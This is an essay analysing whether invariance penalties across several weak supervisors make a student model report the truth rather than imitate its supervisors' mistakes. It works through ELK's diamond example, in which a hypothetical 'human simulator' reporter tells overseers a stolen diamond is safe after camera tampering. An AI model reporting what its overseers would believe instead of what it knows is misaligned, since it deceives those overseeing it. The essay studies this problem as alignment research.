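# Whether invariance across supervisors separates truthful predictors from supervisor simulators

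## The problem: a student can learn the facts or learn what its supervisors say

Most machine learning models learn from labels, which are answers that a person or another program attaches to the training inputs. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. The person or program that supplies the labels is the supervisor, and the model in training is the student. Usually the supervisor knows at least as much as the student, but in weak-to-strong training a more capable student learns from a less capable supervisor that is sometimes wrong. Researchers care about this case because people may have to train future models on questions that no person can answer reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard laboratory version, in which a small language model stands in for the human supervisor.

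The usual score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers who spent a week tuning earlier methods recovered 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. A team of AI agents working on the same small models reached 0.97. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

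A student that beats its supervisor has not copied every answer, but its agreement with the supervisor is a poor guide to what it has learned instead. Suppose a supervisor is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A student that always gives the true answer agrees with the supervisor on 90% of them. So does a student that copies the supervisor but makes a random error in copying one answer in ten, although it is right only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Pushing agreement higher would make the truthful student less accurate, since a student in full agreement is only as accurate as its supervisor. Clean labels, meaning labels known to be correct independently of the supervisor, would distinguish the two students, but they mostly don't exist for the questions that motivate weak-to-strong training.

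There are reasons to expect either outcome. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point out that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first. If the student already knows the subject well, the truth may be a simpler fit to the labels than the truth plus scattered mistakes, so the student may not learn the mistakes. But when the mistakes are systematic, and a short rule such as "agree with the user" reproduces many of them, learning that rule lowers the training loss substantially, so training pushes the student toward it.

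### The diamond and the camera

The best-known example of the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a vault built to protect a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera feed so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the plan is good. But some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

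To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply its training labels in simple situations, where they can be confident of what happened. Two quite different reporters fit such labels:

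- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what sits at every position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and outputs "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe, and outputs that.

With the tampered camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. In training, though, the two have identical loss as long as the human labellers make no mistakes. When the labellers do make a mistake, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside, since the problem is hard enough without them. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor's labels contain mistakes from the start.

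The general problem of training a model to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check, is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), after the paper of that name. Several proposed solutions have since met counterexamples. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Honesty here means reporting one's beliefs, so an honest student is right only where its beliefs are accurate. Those are the cases in which a strong student has something to teach its supervisors.

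### Environments and invariance penalties

All of this assumes a single source of labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) observes that in practice there are often several at once, such as models of different sizes, hand-written rules, AI judges, and human experts. If different supervisors make different mistakes, perhaps training can discount whatever changes from one supervisor to the next and keep what stays the same.

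Machine learning already has tools for something close to this, though researchers built them for another purpose. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the model can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but varies between them, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same.

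Each country here is an environment, one of the separate data sources over which the trainer demands invariance. Write $X^e$ for an input drawn from environment $e$ and $Y^e$ for its label. The risk of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss against the labels found there:

$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function, such as squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the environment's data. Pooled training (the literature calls it empirical risk minimization) merges all the data and minimises the average loss, ignoring which environment each example came from.

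In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, which in turn causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ in two environments, one with a noise variance of 10 and the other with 20. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A model trained on the pooled data therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$, which improves the fit even though its relation to $Y$ changes with the environment.

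Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the remedy they propose. It splits the predictor into two stages: a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into an answer. The whole predictor is $w\circ\Phi$, meaning $\Phi$ first and then $w$. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of training environments, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every }e\in\mathcal{E}$$

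The $\bar w$ in the constraint stands for any rival classifier on the same features. So the constraint admits only those features for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment at once, and the sum then favours the best-fitting predictor among those that remain. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best classifier is simply the expected label given the features. The constraint is then equivalent to

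$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h\big]$$

for every pair of environments $e,e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. In words, the same features must go with the same expected label everywhere. Grass fails this test, since a green background makes "cow" more likely in one country than in the other. A predictor with no features at all passes it whenever the average label is the same everywhere, which is why the objective needs its first part too. Invariance alone is cheap.

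The constrained problem is hard to solve, because every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore give a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire predictor, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on its output, fixed at 1.0. The gradient $\nabla_w$ measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if the multiplier moved away from 1, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is its squared size. If scaling all the outputs up or down would lower the risk in some environment, the gradient there is nonzero and adds to the penalty. The number $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the penalty's weight. With squared error the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)(\Phi(X^e)-Y^e)]$, so the penalty is zero when outputs multiplied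 by errors average to zero in every environment. This condition is weaker than the equality of expected labels above, because errors at different feature values can cancel.

A simpler penalty works on the risks directly. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, the risk variance penalty:

$$\min_f\;\;\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^e(f)$$

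where $m$ is the number of environments, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of their $m$ risks, and $\beta\ge 0$ is a weight. At $\beta=0$ this is pooled training. As $\beta$ grows, equal risks matter more and more, to the point where the optimiser may raise the risk in the easiest environment just to bring it level with the others. Equal risks also require more than IRM does. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, note that IRM rests on an invariant expected label given the features, while the variance penalty rests on invariance of the label's whole distribution. Noise is part of that distribution, and Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx does poorly when some environments have noisier labels than others. Supervisors of unequal skill are environments of just that kind.

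On the problems they were made for, these penalties can remove a shortcut, but somebody has to know how strong to make them. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training and the opposite label at test time. Krueger and colleagues report test accuracy of 17.1% for pooled training, 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for V-REx. Using shape perfectly would give 75%. But on the DomainBed benchmark's version of the task, they chose each method's settings using only data from the training environments, and the three methods scored 52.0%, 51.8% and 52.1%.

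### Supervisors as environments

The proposal under test keeps the formulas but treats the data that each supervisor labelled as one environment. The penalty then applies to any relation between input and label that varies across supervisors. IRM depends on misleading correlations varying across environments while the relevant relation stays fixed (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026). The hope is that supervisors' mistakes will vary like the grass, while the truth stays fixed like the cow.

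Treating each supervisor as a separate data source has a precedent in crowdsourcing. *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treated each of 47 crowd workers as a separate domain and counted every label as correct relative to the worker who gave it. The workers marked names in news text. In one example, "Andrea Ferrigate sprinted to his World Cup win", one of three workers left the first name out of the person's name. The other two marked the full name correctly but also marked "World Cup" as an organisation, which the expert did not. The missing first name is an individual quirk, an error that one supervisor makes and the others do not. If the first worker had also marked "World Cup" as an organisation, that would have been a shared error, one that all the supervisors make on the same input.

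Zhang and colleagues modelled the differences between workers instead of penalising them. They gave the network a separate vector for each worker, and fed in the average of all the vectors to predict what an expert would mark. This scored 77.95 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 74.36 for pooled training. So a student with access to a supervisor's identity can use it to predict better. This matters because, with several supervisors, there is more than one kind of student that fits the diamond story's description of a human simulator.

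Suppose three guards label videos of the vault. Guard A takes any flicker in the picture for a theft; guards B and C do not. None of the three can detect a well-made fake feed. Four students could come out of training on their labels:

| Student | Steady picture, diamond there | Flickering picture, diamond there | Fake feed, diamond gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful student | safe | safe | gone |
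| Single-supervisor copier (of A) | safe | gone | safe |
| Supervisor-conditioned simulator | safe | gone if A is labelling, otherwise safe | safe |
| Shared-belief student | safe | safe | safe |

The truthful student's answers match the facts, even where the guards are wrong. The single-supervisor copier gives one guard's answers on every input, whoever is labelling. The supervisor-conditioned simulator works out which guard is labelling, either from an explicit tag, like the workers' vectors, or only from clues in the input, and gives that guard's answer. Harris and colleagues train for this behaviour on purpose. They attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, then ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve.

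The shared-belief student gives the answers implied by the beliefs all the guards share, without any one guard's quirks, such as A's trouble with flicker. It differs from the truthful student only in the last column, where every training label is "safe".

That column is awkward because of what $Y^e$ now stands for. In the cow example the label was the animal in the photograph. Here it is what supervisor $e$ said, and a low risk means only that the student predicted the supervisors' answers well. Li and Cai write each supervisor's answers as the truth plus that supervisor's own error. With $t$ for the truth and $\varepsilon_e$ for the error of supervisor $e$, the expected label in the IRM condition becomes

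$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[t(X^e)\mid\Phi(X^e)=h\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_e(X^e)\mid\Phi(X^e)=h\big]$$

If all the supervisors label the same mix of inputs, the first term on the right is the same for each of them and cancels when one compares two supervisors. The remaining condition is that, given the features, the average error must be the same for every supervisor, though it need not be zero. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes a similar limit for language models, treating the contexts in which a user might ask a question (a persona, a discipline, a language) as environments. Comparing one model's answers across these contexts can expose artefacts of framing, but not errors shared across the model's whole training corpus. To detect those errors, the paper suggests using outside environments, such as different models, retrieved documents or experiments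 on the world.

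## A worked example: which students pass an invariance penalty

A small constructed example shows what the condition on average errors can and cannot rule out. Three supervisors answer yes or no on the same 100 inputs. All three are wrong on the same 10, as the guards are with a well-made fake feed. Each is also wrong on 10 inputs that the other two get right, as guard A is with flicker. All three are right on the remaining 60. So each supervisor is 80% accurate, and any two disagree on 20 inputs.

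A student's risk is the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the supervisor's. The truthful student differs from supervisor 1 on the 10 shared errors and on supervisor 1's 10 quirks, so its risk is 20%. The shared-belief student repeats the shared errors and differs only on the quirks, so its risk is 10%. A copier of supervisor 1 never differs from supervisor 1, but it differs from supervisor 2 on 20 inputs because it has supervisor 1's quirks and lacks supervisor 2's.

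| Student | Wrong about the facts | Risk against supervisor 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Variance of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful student | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Shared-belief student | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Copier of supervisor 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0.0089 |

The copier's average risk is 0.133, so its variance is (0.133² + 0.067² + 0.067²)/3, or about 0.0089. The other two students have no variance at all. A risk variance penalty therefore counts against the copier, as hoped, and treats truth and shared belief alike. (The example assumes that nothing in an input gives away who labelled it, since a supervisor-conditioned simulator could otherwise have zero risk against all three.)

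### With equal data, a majority vote is enough

A majority vote removes the quirks even without the penalty, because two supervisors outvote one on every quirk. The majority answer is right on 90 inputs and wrong on the 10 shared errors, so it matches the shared-belief student's answer on every input.

Pooled training also selects the shared-belief student, without an explicit vote. If the supervisors supply equal amounts of data, the average risk is 10% for the shared-belief student, 13.3% for the copier and 20% for the truthful student. No student can get below 10%, because any answer to one of the 30 disputed inputs differs from at least one of the three supervisors. Since the shared-belief student already fits best, adding the penalty doesn't change which student is selected.

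Voting is a fair baseline, since *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains a model to grade steps of biological reasoning, describes the weak-to-strong field as adopting "naive majority voting". An invariance penalty requires a record of which supervisor gave each label, as well as a weight, so it should do something that a vote cannot.

Voting does not work on inputs that only one supervisor has seen. *QuMAB* (2025), a method for modelling individual annotators, starts from the fact that in real crowdsourcing each person labels only a small part of the data, and most samples get their labels from different, often disjoint, groups. Training on the pooled labels can still average out individual quirks if the student generalises between similar inputs. If guards A, B and C each label a different third of the flickering videos, two thirds of the labels on these videos are right, and the student learns that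 flicker is harmless. This averaging becomes unreliable when the supervisors contribute unequal numbers of labels.

### One supervisor supplies most of the labels

Suppose that supervisor 1 supplies 80% of the labels and the other two 10% each. Write $\pi_e$ for the share of labels that comes from supervisor $e$. Pooled training minimises the first term below, and the risk variance penalty adds the second:

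$$J(f)=\sum_{e}\pi_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),R^2(f),R^3(f)\big)$$

The first term is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.04 for the copier, 0.10 for the shared-belief student, and 0.20 for the truthful student. Pooled training now selects the copier, the least accurate of the three.

The penalty can reverse that choice. The copier's total is $0.04+0.0089\beta$, while the shared-belief student's stays at 0.10 whatever the weight $\beta$. The totals are equal at $\beta=0.06/0.00889=6.75$, and above that weight the shared-belief student has the lower total. The penalty then does what its supporters intend, which is to stop the student from copying the loudest supervisor.

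The weight needed depends on the data. Pooled training starts to prefer the copier once supervisor 1 supplies more than half of the labels. A weight of 2.25 is enough to reverse this preference when supervisor 1 supplies 60% of the labels, but at 80% the weight must be 6.75. Rarer quirks need much larger weights. If each supervisor has quirks on a fraction $q$ of the inputs, the copier gains $0.6q$ in weighted risk at the 80% skew, and its variance is $\tfrac{8}{9}q^2$. The threshold is then $0.675/q$, so quirks on 1% of the inputs need a weight of 67.5. The trainer also has no clean labels for tuning the weight. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, knew of no principled way to choose the corresponding weight in IRM, though *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) offers a tuning scheme for a variant of the variance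 penalty.

A student does not have to copy all of a supervisor's quirks or none. Let it repeat the shared errors plus a share $s$ of supervisor 1's quirks. Its risk against supervisor 1 falls to $0.1-0.1s$, and its risk against each of the others rises to $0.1+0.1s$. The objective becomes

$$J(s)=0.10-0.06\,s+0.00889\,\beta s^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $s=3.375/\beta$ once the weight $\beta$ is above 3.375. Below that, the student copies all of supervisor 1's quirks. At the supposed threshold of 6.75 it still copies half of them, and at a weight of 34 about a tenth. The penalty reduces the copying gradually because a small departure from equal risks adds very little to the penalty. The variance grows with the square of $s$, while the gain in fit grows in proportion to $s$.

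Skews of this kind are common. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) found that in four of the eight datasets it examined, a small group of annotators had created most of the examples. When Anthropic collected data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of it. The researchers judged these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, rather than by their accuracy, and later found that crowdworkers agreed with the researchers' choices only about 63% of the time.

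*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that five of the 132 people who wrote CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, produced about 70% of it. On OpenBookQA, a similar set, a model's accuracy fell by up to 23 points on questions from people whose work it had not trained on. Those people wrote the questions as well as the answers, so part of the fall may come from their writing style rather than their mistakes.

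#### A simpler remedy for the skew

A simpler way to deal with an overrepresented supervisor is to count every supervisor equally. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, call this environment-balanced training and define it as minimizing the sum of each environment's average loss, however many examples the environment has. In the example, the three risks add up to 0.30 for the shared-belief student and 0.40 for the copier, so this objective favors the shared-belief student without a penalty.

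The published formula for the variance penalty already includes this balancing. Krueger and colleagues add the risks without weights, whereas pooled training weights each risk by the size of its dataset. Switching from ordinary pooled training to their method on skewed data therefore changes the weighting as well as adding the penalty, and in this example the change in weighting accounts for the whole effect. The figure of 6.75 applies to a trainer who keeps the skewed weights and adds the penalty.

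The penalty can still be useful after balancing, because real students also memorise. A student can learn a supervisor's quirks as a rule if they follow one, such as "flicker means theft", but it can reproduce scattered slips only by memorising individual labels, which large networks can do. Qiao and Low studied this second case and found that the gradient of the IRMv1 objective reverses once the model becomes too confident about a training example, so under a strong penalty the model stops short of memorising it. V-REx behaves similarly.

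They tested this on the coloured digits, with 25% of the labels randomly wrong and training four times as long as usual. Pooled training memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not. This difference comes from how the optimiser moves, not from the penalty's minimum, since a network that had memorised every label would have zero, and therefore equal, risk in every environment.

The advantage mostly disappeared on photographs. With 10% of labels wrong, Qiao and Low measured accuracy on the group of images where each method did worst. On a bird dataset split into two environments, V-REx scored 66.6%, pooled training 64.6% and IRM 63.3%. On another version of the same data, with four environments, pooled training scored 61.4%, V-REx 59.2% and IRM 58.8%. They found no clear evidence that resistance to noisy labels improved performance. One reason they suggest is that the environments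 differed too little. The misleading correlation varied by 10 percentage points between environments for the coloured digits, but by less than 2 in the two-environment photograph sets. Supervisors with similar habits would present the same problem.

### Why no weight favours the truth

In every comparison so far, the truthful student has ranked below the shared-belief student. A short proof shows that this ranking doesn't depend on the particular numbers used.

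Let $C$ be the set of inputs on which all the supervisors are wrong. They give the same wrong label there, so write $s(x)$ for that common label. Now take two students, $f$ and $f'$, that agree everywhere outside $C$. For any loss function, and for every supervisor $e$,

$$R^e(f)-R^e(f')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell(f(X),s(X))-\ell(f'(X),s(X))\big)\,\mathbf{1}_{X\in C}\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{X\in C}$ is 1 if the input lies in $C$ and 0 otherwise. Outside $C$ the two students give the same answers, so their losses cancel. Inside $C$ the label is the same whoever gave it. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $e$.

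Let $f$ be the truthful student and $f'$ the shared-belief student. With the share of differing answers as the risk, the difference in losses is 1 throughout $C$, so the truthful student's risk is higher by $c$, the probability of a shared error, against each of the supervisors. Adding a constant to a set of numbers doesn't change their variance. Therefore

$$J(\text{truthful})-J(\text{shared belief})=c\qquad\text{for every }\beta\ge 0$$

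In the example, $c$ is 0.10. The truthful student is behind by 0.10 whether the penalty weight is zero or a million.

The argument needs two conditions. First, the quirks must fall outside the shared errors, so that all supervisors give the same wrong answer to any given question in $C$. This is automatic with yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. With more possible answers, supervisors could all be wrong in different ways, and the identity would no longer hold. Second, all supervisors must label the same mix of inputs, so that shared errors are equally frequent in each one's data.

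More generally, the variance penalty does not depend on what the student does on inputs where the supervisors are unanimous. These make up 70 of the 100 inputs, counting the 10 shared errors and the 60 easy ones. A student that answered all 60 easy inputs wrongly would also have equal risks across supervisors. Only the size of its risks rules it out, and the size of the risks also counts against the truthful student. This is because a student is scored on unanimous inputs only by whether it matches the labels, which are wrong on the shared errors.

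Arjovsky and colleagues come close to this point in the imaginary conversation between two graduate students that closes their paper. One student observes that if annotation is nearly deterministic and works the same way in every environment, then the expected annotation given the input is invariant. They treat this as good news because it explains why ordinary training predicts human labels so well. The invariance is less welcome when people share a mistake, because the way they arrive at it also stays the same across environments.

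Once the penalty has removed the quirks, the student's bias toward simple patterns could lead it to predict the truth rather than the shared belief, but only if that bias outweighs a disadvantage of $c$ in the training loss. The penalty does not strengthen this bias. A fourth supervisor who is not fooled, or a set of clean labels, would at least add new information.

### The same example under the IRM condition

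The IRM condition compares expected labels instead of risks, so it could in principle separate students that the variance penalty cannot.

To apply the penalty, we code yes as +1 and no as −1, and assume that the true answer is yes for half the inputs of each kind. We use half the squared error as the loss, $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$, as Kamath and colleagues do. The student may now give answers between −1 and +1, and it should, because answering exactly +1 is overconfident when the supervisors will sometimes say no.

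The shared-belief student agrees with each supervisor on 90 of 100 inputs. When it answers yes, the average label is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so it should output 0.8 instead of 1. For the truthful student, which agrees with each supervisor on 80 inputs, the same calculation gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Scaling a student's answers by its best multiplier $r$ leaves a loss of $\tfrac12(1-r^2)$.

| Student | Best multiplier for supervisor 1 | For 2 | For 3 | Meets the IRM condition | Loss |
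|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful student | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.32 |
| Shared-belief student | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes | 0.18 |
| Copier of supervisor 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | – |

No single multiplier works for the copier across all supervisors, because when the copier says yes, supervisor 1 certainly says yes but the others only probably do. IRM therefore excludes it. The other two students pass, and IRM selects the shared-belief student because its loss is lower, at 0.18.

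The figures 0.8 and 0.18 also appear in Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a simplified version of the coloured digits, where a digit's shape gives the label, except that 10% of labels are flipped at random. The right answer there is 0.8 times the shape. The arithmetic is the same whether the stable feature is a fact about the world or a belief that all the supervisors hold.

In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, two features are both invariant across all environments, and IRM picks whichever happens to have the lower loss on the training environments. That feature can have the higher worst-case loss in other environments. The problem is worse with the three supervisors because it doesn't come from sampling chance. More labels from the same supervisors would only confirm that shared belief fits better.

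#### A flag for disputed inputs

The shared-belief student can lower its loss further, while staying invariant, by also learning to recognise the kind of input on which supervisors disagree. In the guards' case, it would notice that a video flickers, without knowing which guard will label it.

On the 70 undisputed inputs all the supervisors give the label that the student expects, so it can output a full +1 or −1 and have no loss there. On the 30 disputed inputs each supervisor agrees with it on 20 and disagrees on 10, so the average label is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a yes. This holds for all three supervisors, and the condition is still met. The loss is

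$$0.7\times 0+0.3\times\tfrac12\big(1-\tfrac19\big)\approx 0.133$$

The student is certain about the 10 inputs where every supervisor is wrong, but unsure about the 30 where its own answer is right. Anyone who took its confidence as a measure of reliability would trust it most on a set of answers that includes all of its mistakes. Giving the truthful student the same flag helps it only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.305, because it still has to hedge on the undisputed inputs, where the supervisors contradict it on one in seven.

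Pooled training also produces this flagged student when the data are equal, so IRM changes nothing in that case. For squared error, the best prediction for each input is the average of its labels, which is ±1 where the supervisors agree and ±1/3 where one of the three dissents.

With supervisor 1 supplying 80% of the labels, IRM does make a difference. The pooled average on supervisor 1's quirks is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 times the truth, so the student leans towards supervisor 1's errors. The IRM condition removes this lean completely. To see why, write $\Phi$ for the student's output. Even the weaker condition behind IRMv1 requires $\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y^e]=\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]$ for each supervisor. Substituting this into the loss gives

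$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Phi-Y^e)^2\big]=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]$$

which is the same for all three supervisors, because they label the same inputs. A student that meets the condition therefore has the same loss however one weights the supervisors. The best such student is the one that equal weights would have produced, and that is the flagged student.

So in this example the exact IRM condition and equal weighting both remove the quirks and leave the shared errors untouched. IRMv1, the practical version, can do worse than pooled training. Kamath and colleagues used two training environments in which colour predicted the label wrongly 20% and 25% of the time. The solution IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight grows relied on colour more than pooled training did. When tested where colour was misleading 90% of the time, that solution had a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28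 for pooled training and 0.18 for the exact condition. By the argument just given, this failure cannot occur with three equally accurate supervisors on the same inputs.

### Supervisors of unequal accuracy

The example has so far favored the penalty in one respect, because all three supervisors are equally good. If the 10 shared errors stay but supervisor 1 has quirks on 5% of the inputs, supervisor 2 on 10% and supervisor 3 on 20%, the shared-belief student has risks of 5, 10 and 20%, and the truthful student has risks of 15, 20 and 30%. As the identity requires, each of the truthful student's risks is 10 points higher and both students have the same variance, which is now 0.0039 instead of zero.

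Both students are penalised because some of their supervisors are more erratic than others. A student can reduce the variance by becoming worse. For example, if the shared-belief student also copies 30% of supervisor 3's quirks (6 inputs), it agrees with supervisor 3 more often and with the other two less often.

| Student | Wrong about the facts | Risk against supervisor 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average risk | Variance |
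|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful student | 0% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 21.7% | 0.0039 |
| Shared-belief student | 10% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 11.7% | 0.0039 |
| The same, copying 30% of supervisor 3's quirks | 16% | 11% | 16% | 14% | 13.7% | 0.0004 |
| Best student with exactly equal risks | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15.0% | 0 |

With equal amounts of data, the copying raises the average risk by 0.02 and lowers the variance by about 0.0035, so it lowers the penalized loss once the penalty's weight exceeds 0.02/0.0035, or about 5.8. Krueger and colleagues sum the risks instead of averaging them, which makes this threshold three times as large. Smaller amounts of copying lower the loss at smaller weights, from 3 upwards. At a weight of 15, the best student copies a quarter of supervisor 3's quirks, and at higher weights it also copies some of supervisor 2's. As the weight grows without limit, the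 shares approach three eighths of supervisor 3's quirks and a quarter of supervisor 2's.

A larger weight reduced copying when the data were skewed, but here it increases copying, and the student copies the worst supervisor most. The student in the table's final row is wrong about the facts twice as often as the shared-belief student that pooled training, or a simple majority vote, would have produced. A trainer with both skewed data and unequal supervisors, as most would have, cannot tell from the student's fit to the labels alone whether increasing the weight reduces or increases imitation.

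V-REx does poorly when labels are unequally noisy because, as Krueger and colleagues note, it does not distinguish a model that has failed to learn something from data that are inherently noisy. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with two environments that have different amounts of noise. The best invariant predictor has a loss of 0.1805, but both V-REx and IRMv1 penalize it. When the penalty weight is very large, both methods instead select a predictor that always outputs zero, which has a loss of 0.50.

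Their remedy is meant for noise in the inputs, such as snow on a dog's face, but a supervisor's mistakes are in the labels, which limits how far it carries over. It penalises differences in the correlation between the output and the label, which noise unrelated to the label doesn't change. For students that answer +1 or −1 equally often, that correlation is $1-2R^e$, so the new penalty is four times the old one. The student that reports the truth and the one that reports the shared belief therefore tie again, and imitation is still rewarded.

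A more promising repair is to subtract a baseline from each supervisor's risk before comparing them. Arjovsky and colleagues mention such baselines for another method, as a way to stop noisy environments from dominating. Subtracting the quirk rates of 5, 10 and 20% leaves the shared-belief student with 0, 0 and 0, so the penalty no longer pushes it to imitate individual supervisors. The trainer can find those rates without clean labels. Supervisors 1 and 2 disagree on 15% of the inputs, 1 and 3 on 25%, and 2 and 3 on 30%, so supervisor 1's quirk rate must be (15 + 25 − 30)/2 = 5%. But the truthful student is left with 10, 10 and 10, so its variance is also zero and it still fits 10 percentage points worse than the shared-belief student.

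IRM does not favor imitation in the same way, but neither simple student passes any longer, because the best multiplier differs across supervisors: 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for shared belief, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for truth. To keep the expected label equal across supervisors, a student has to give equal weight to each supervisor's quirks, and supervisor 1 has only 5. The best student that meets the exact condition answers with a confidence of 1/3 on 15 disputed inputs, 5 from each supervisor, and outputs zero on the other 20. It therefore gives no answer on 20 questions that a majority vote gets right, and it is still certain about the 10 shared errors.

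Trusting the better supervisors more, the obvious alternative to using invariance, also needs care. Li and Cai proved that when several weak supervisors are combined, weights computed from the supervisors' own errors can be arbitrarily far from the best weights for a particular student. This is because a student may be unable to reproduce some kinds of error, and only the part it can reproduce matters. Two sets of supervisors whose errors overlap to the same degree can therefore leave the same student with quite different risks.

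Unequal supervisors may also see different inputs, which breaks the second condition of the identity. Suppose that the quirk rates are 5, 10 and 15%, and that a manager sends the hardest cases to the most careful supervisor, so that shared errors make up 15, 10 and 5% of the three supervisors' data. The truthful student then has a risk of 20% against every supervisor, while the shared-belief student's risks are 5, 10 and 15%. A penalty weight above 60 now favours the truthful student over the shared-belief student. But the two kinds of error would offset each other like this only by coincidence, and if the hardest cases went to the least careful supervisor, the penalty would count against the truthful student instead. Even in the favourable case, both students do worse than one that repeats the shared errors and copies a quarter of supervisor 2's quirks and a third of supervisor 3's, which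 has a risk of 12.5% against all three supervisors.

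## Theorems on removing individual quirks: how many supervisors, and whether the student can tell them apart

In the worked example, three supervisors made neatly separated mistakes, and nothing in an input showed who had labelled it. Several theorems cover more general cases and give conditions under which invariance removes the features that vary between environments. But they concern environments whose inputs differ, such as photographs from two countries, while the labelling process stays the same. Supervisors differ in the labelling itself, so applying the theorems to them is an interpretation that the proofs do not cover.

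The mismatch is clearest in a result from *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026). The result assumes, among other things, that the rule by which a label follows from its direct causes is the same in every environment. Under that assumption, and with enough variation between environments, a set of features is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects. A guard who mistakes flicker for theft breaks the assumption, because he and his colleagues label the same video differently.

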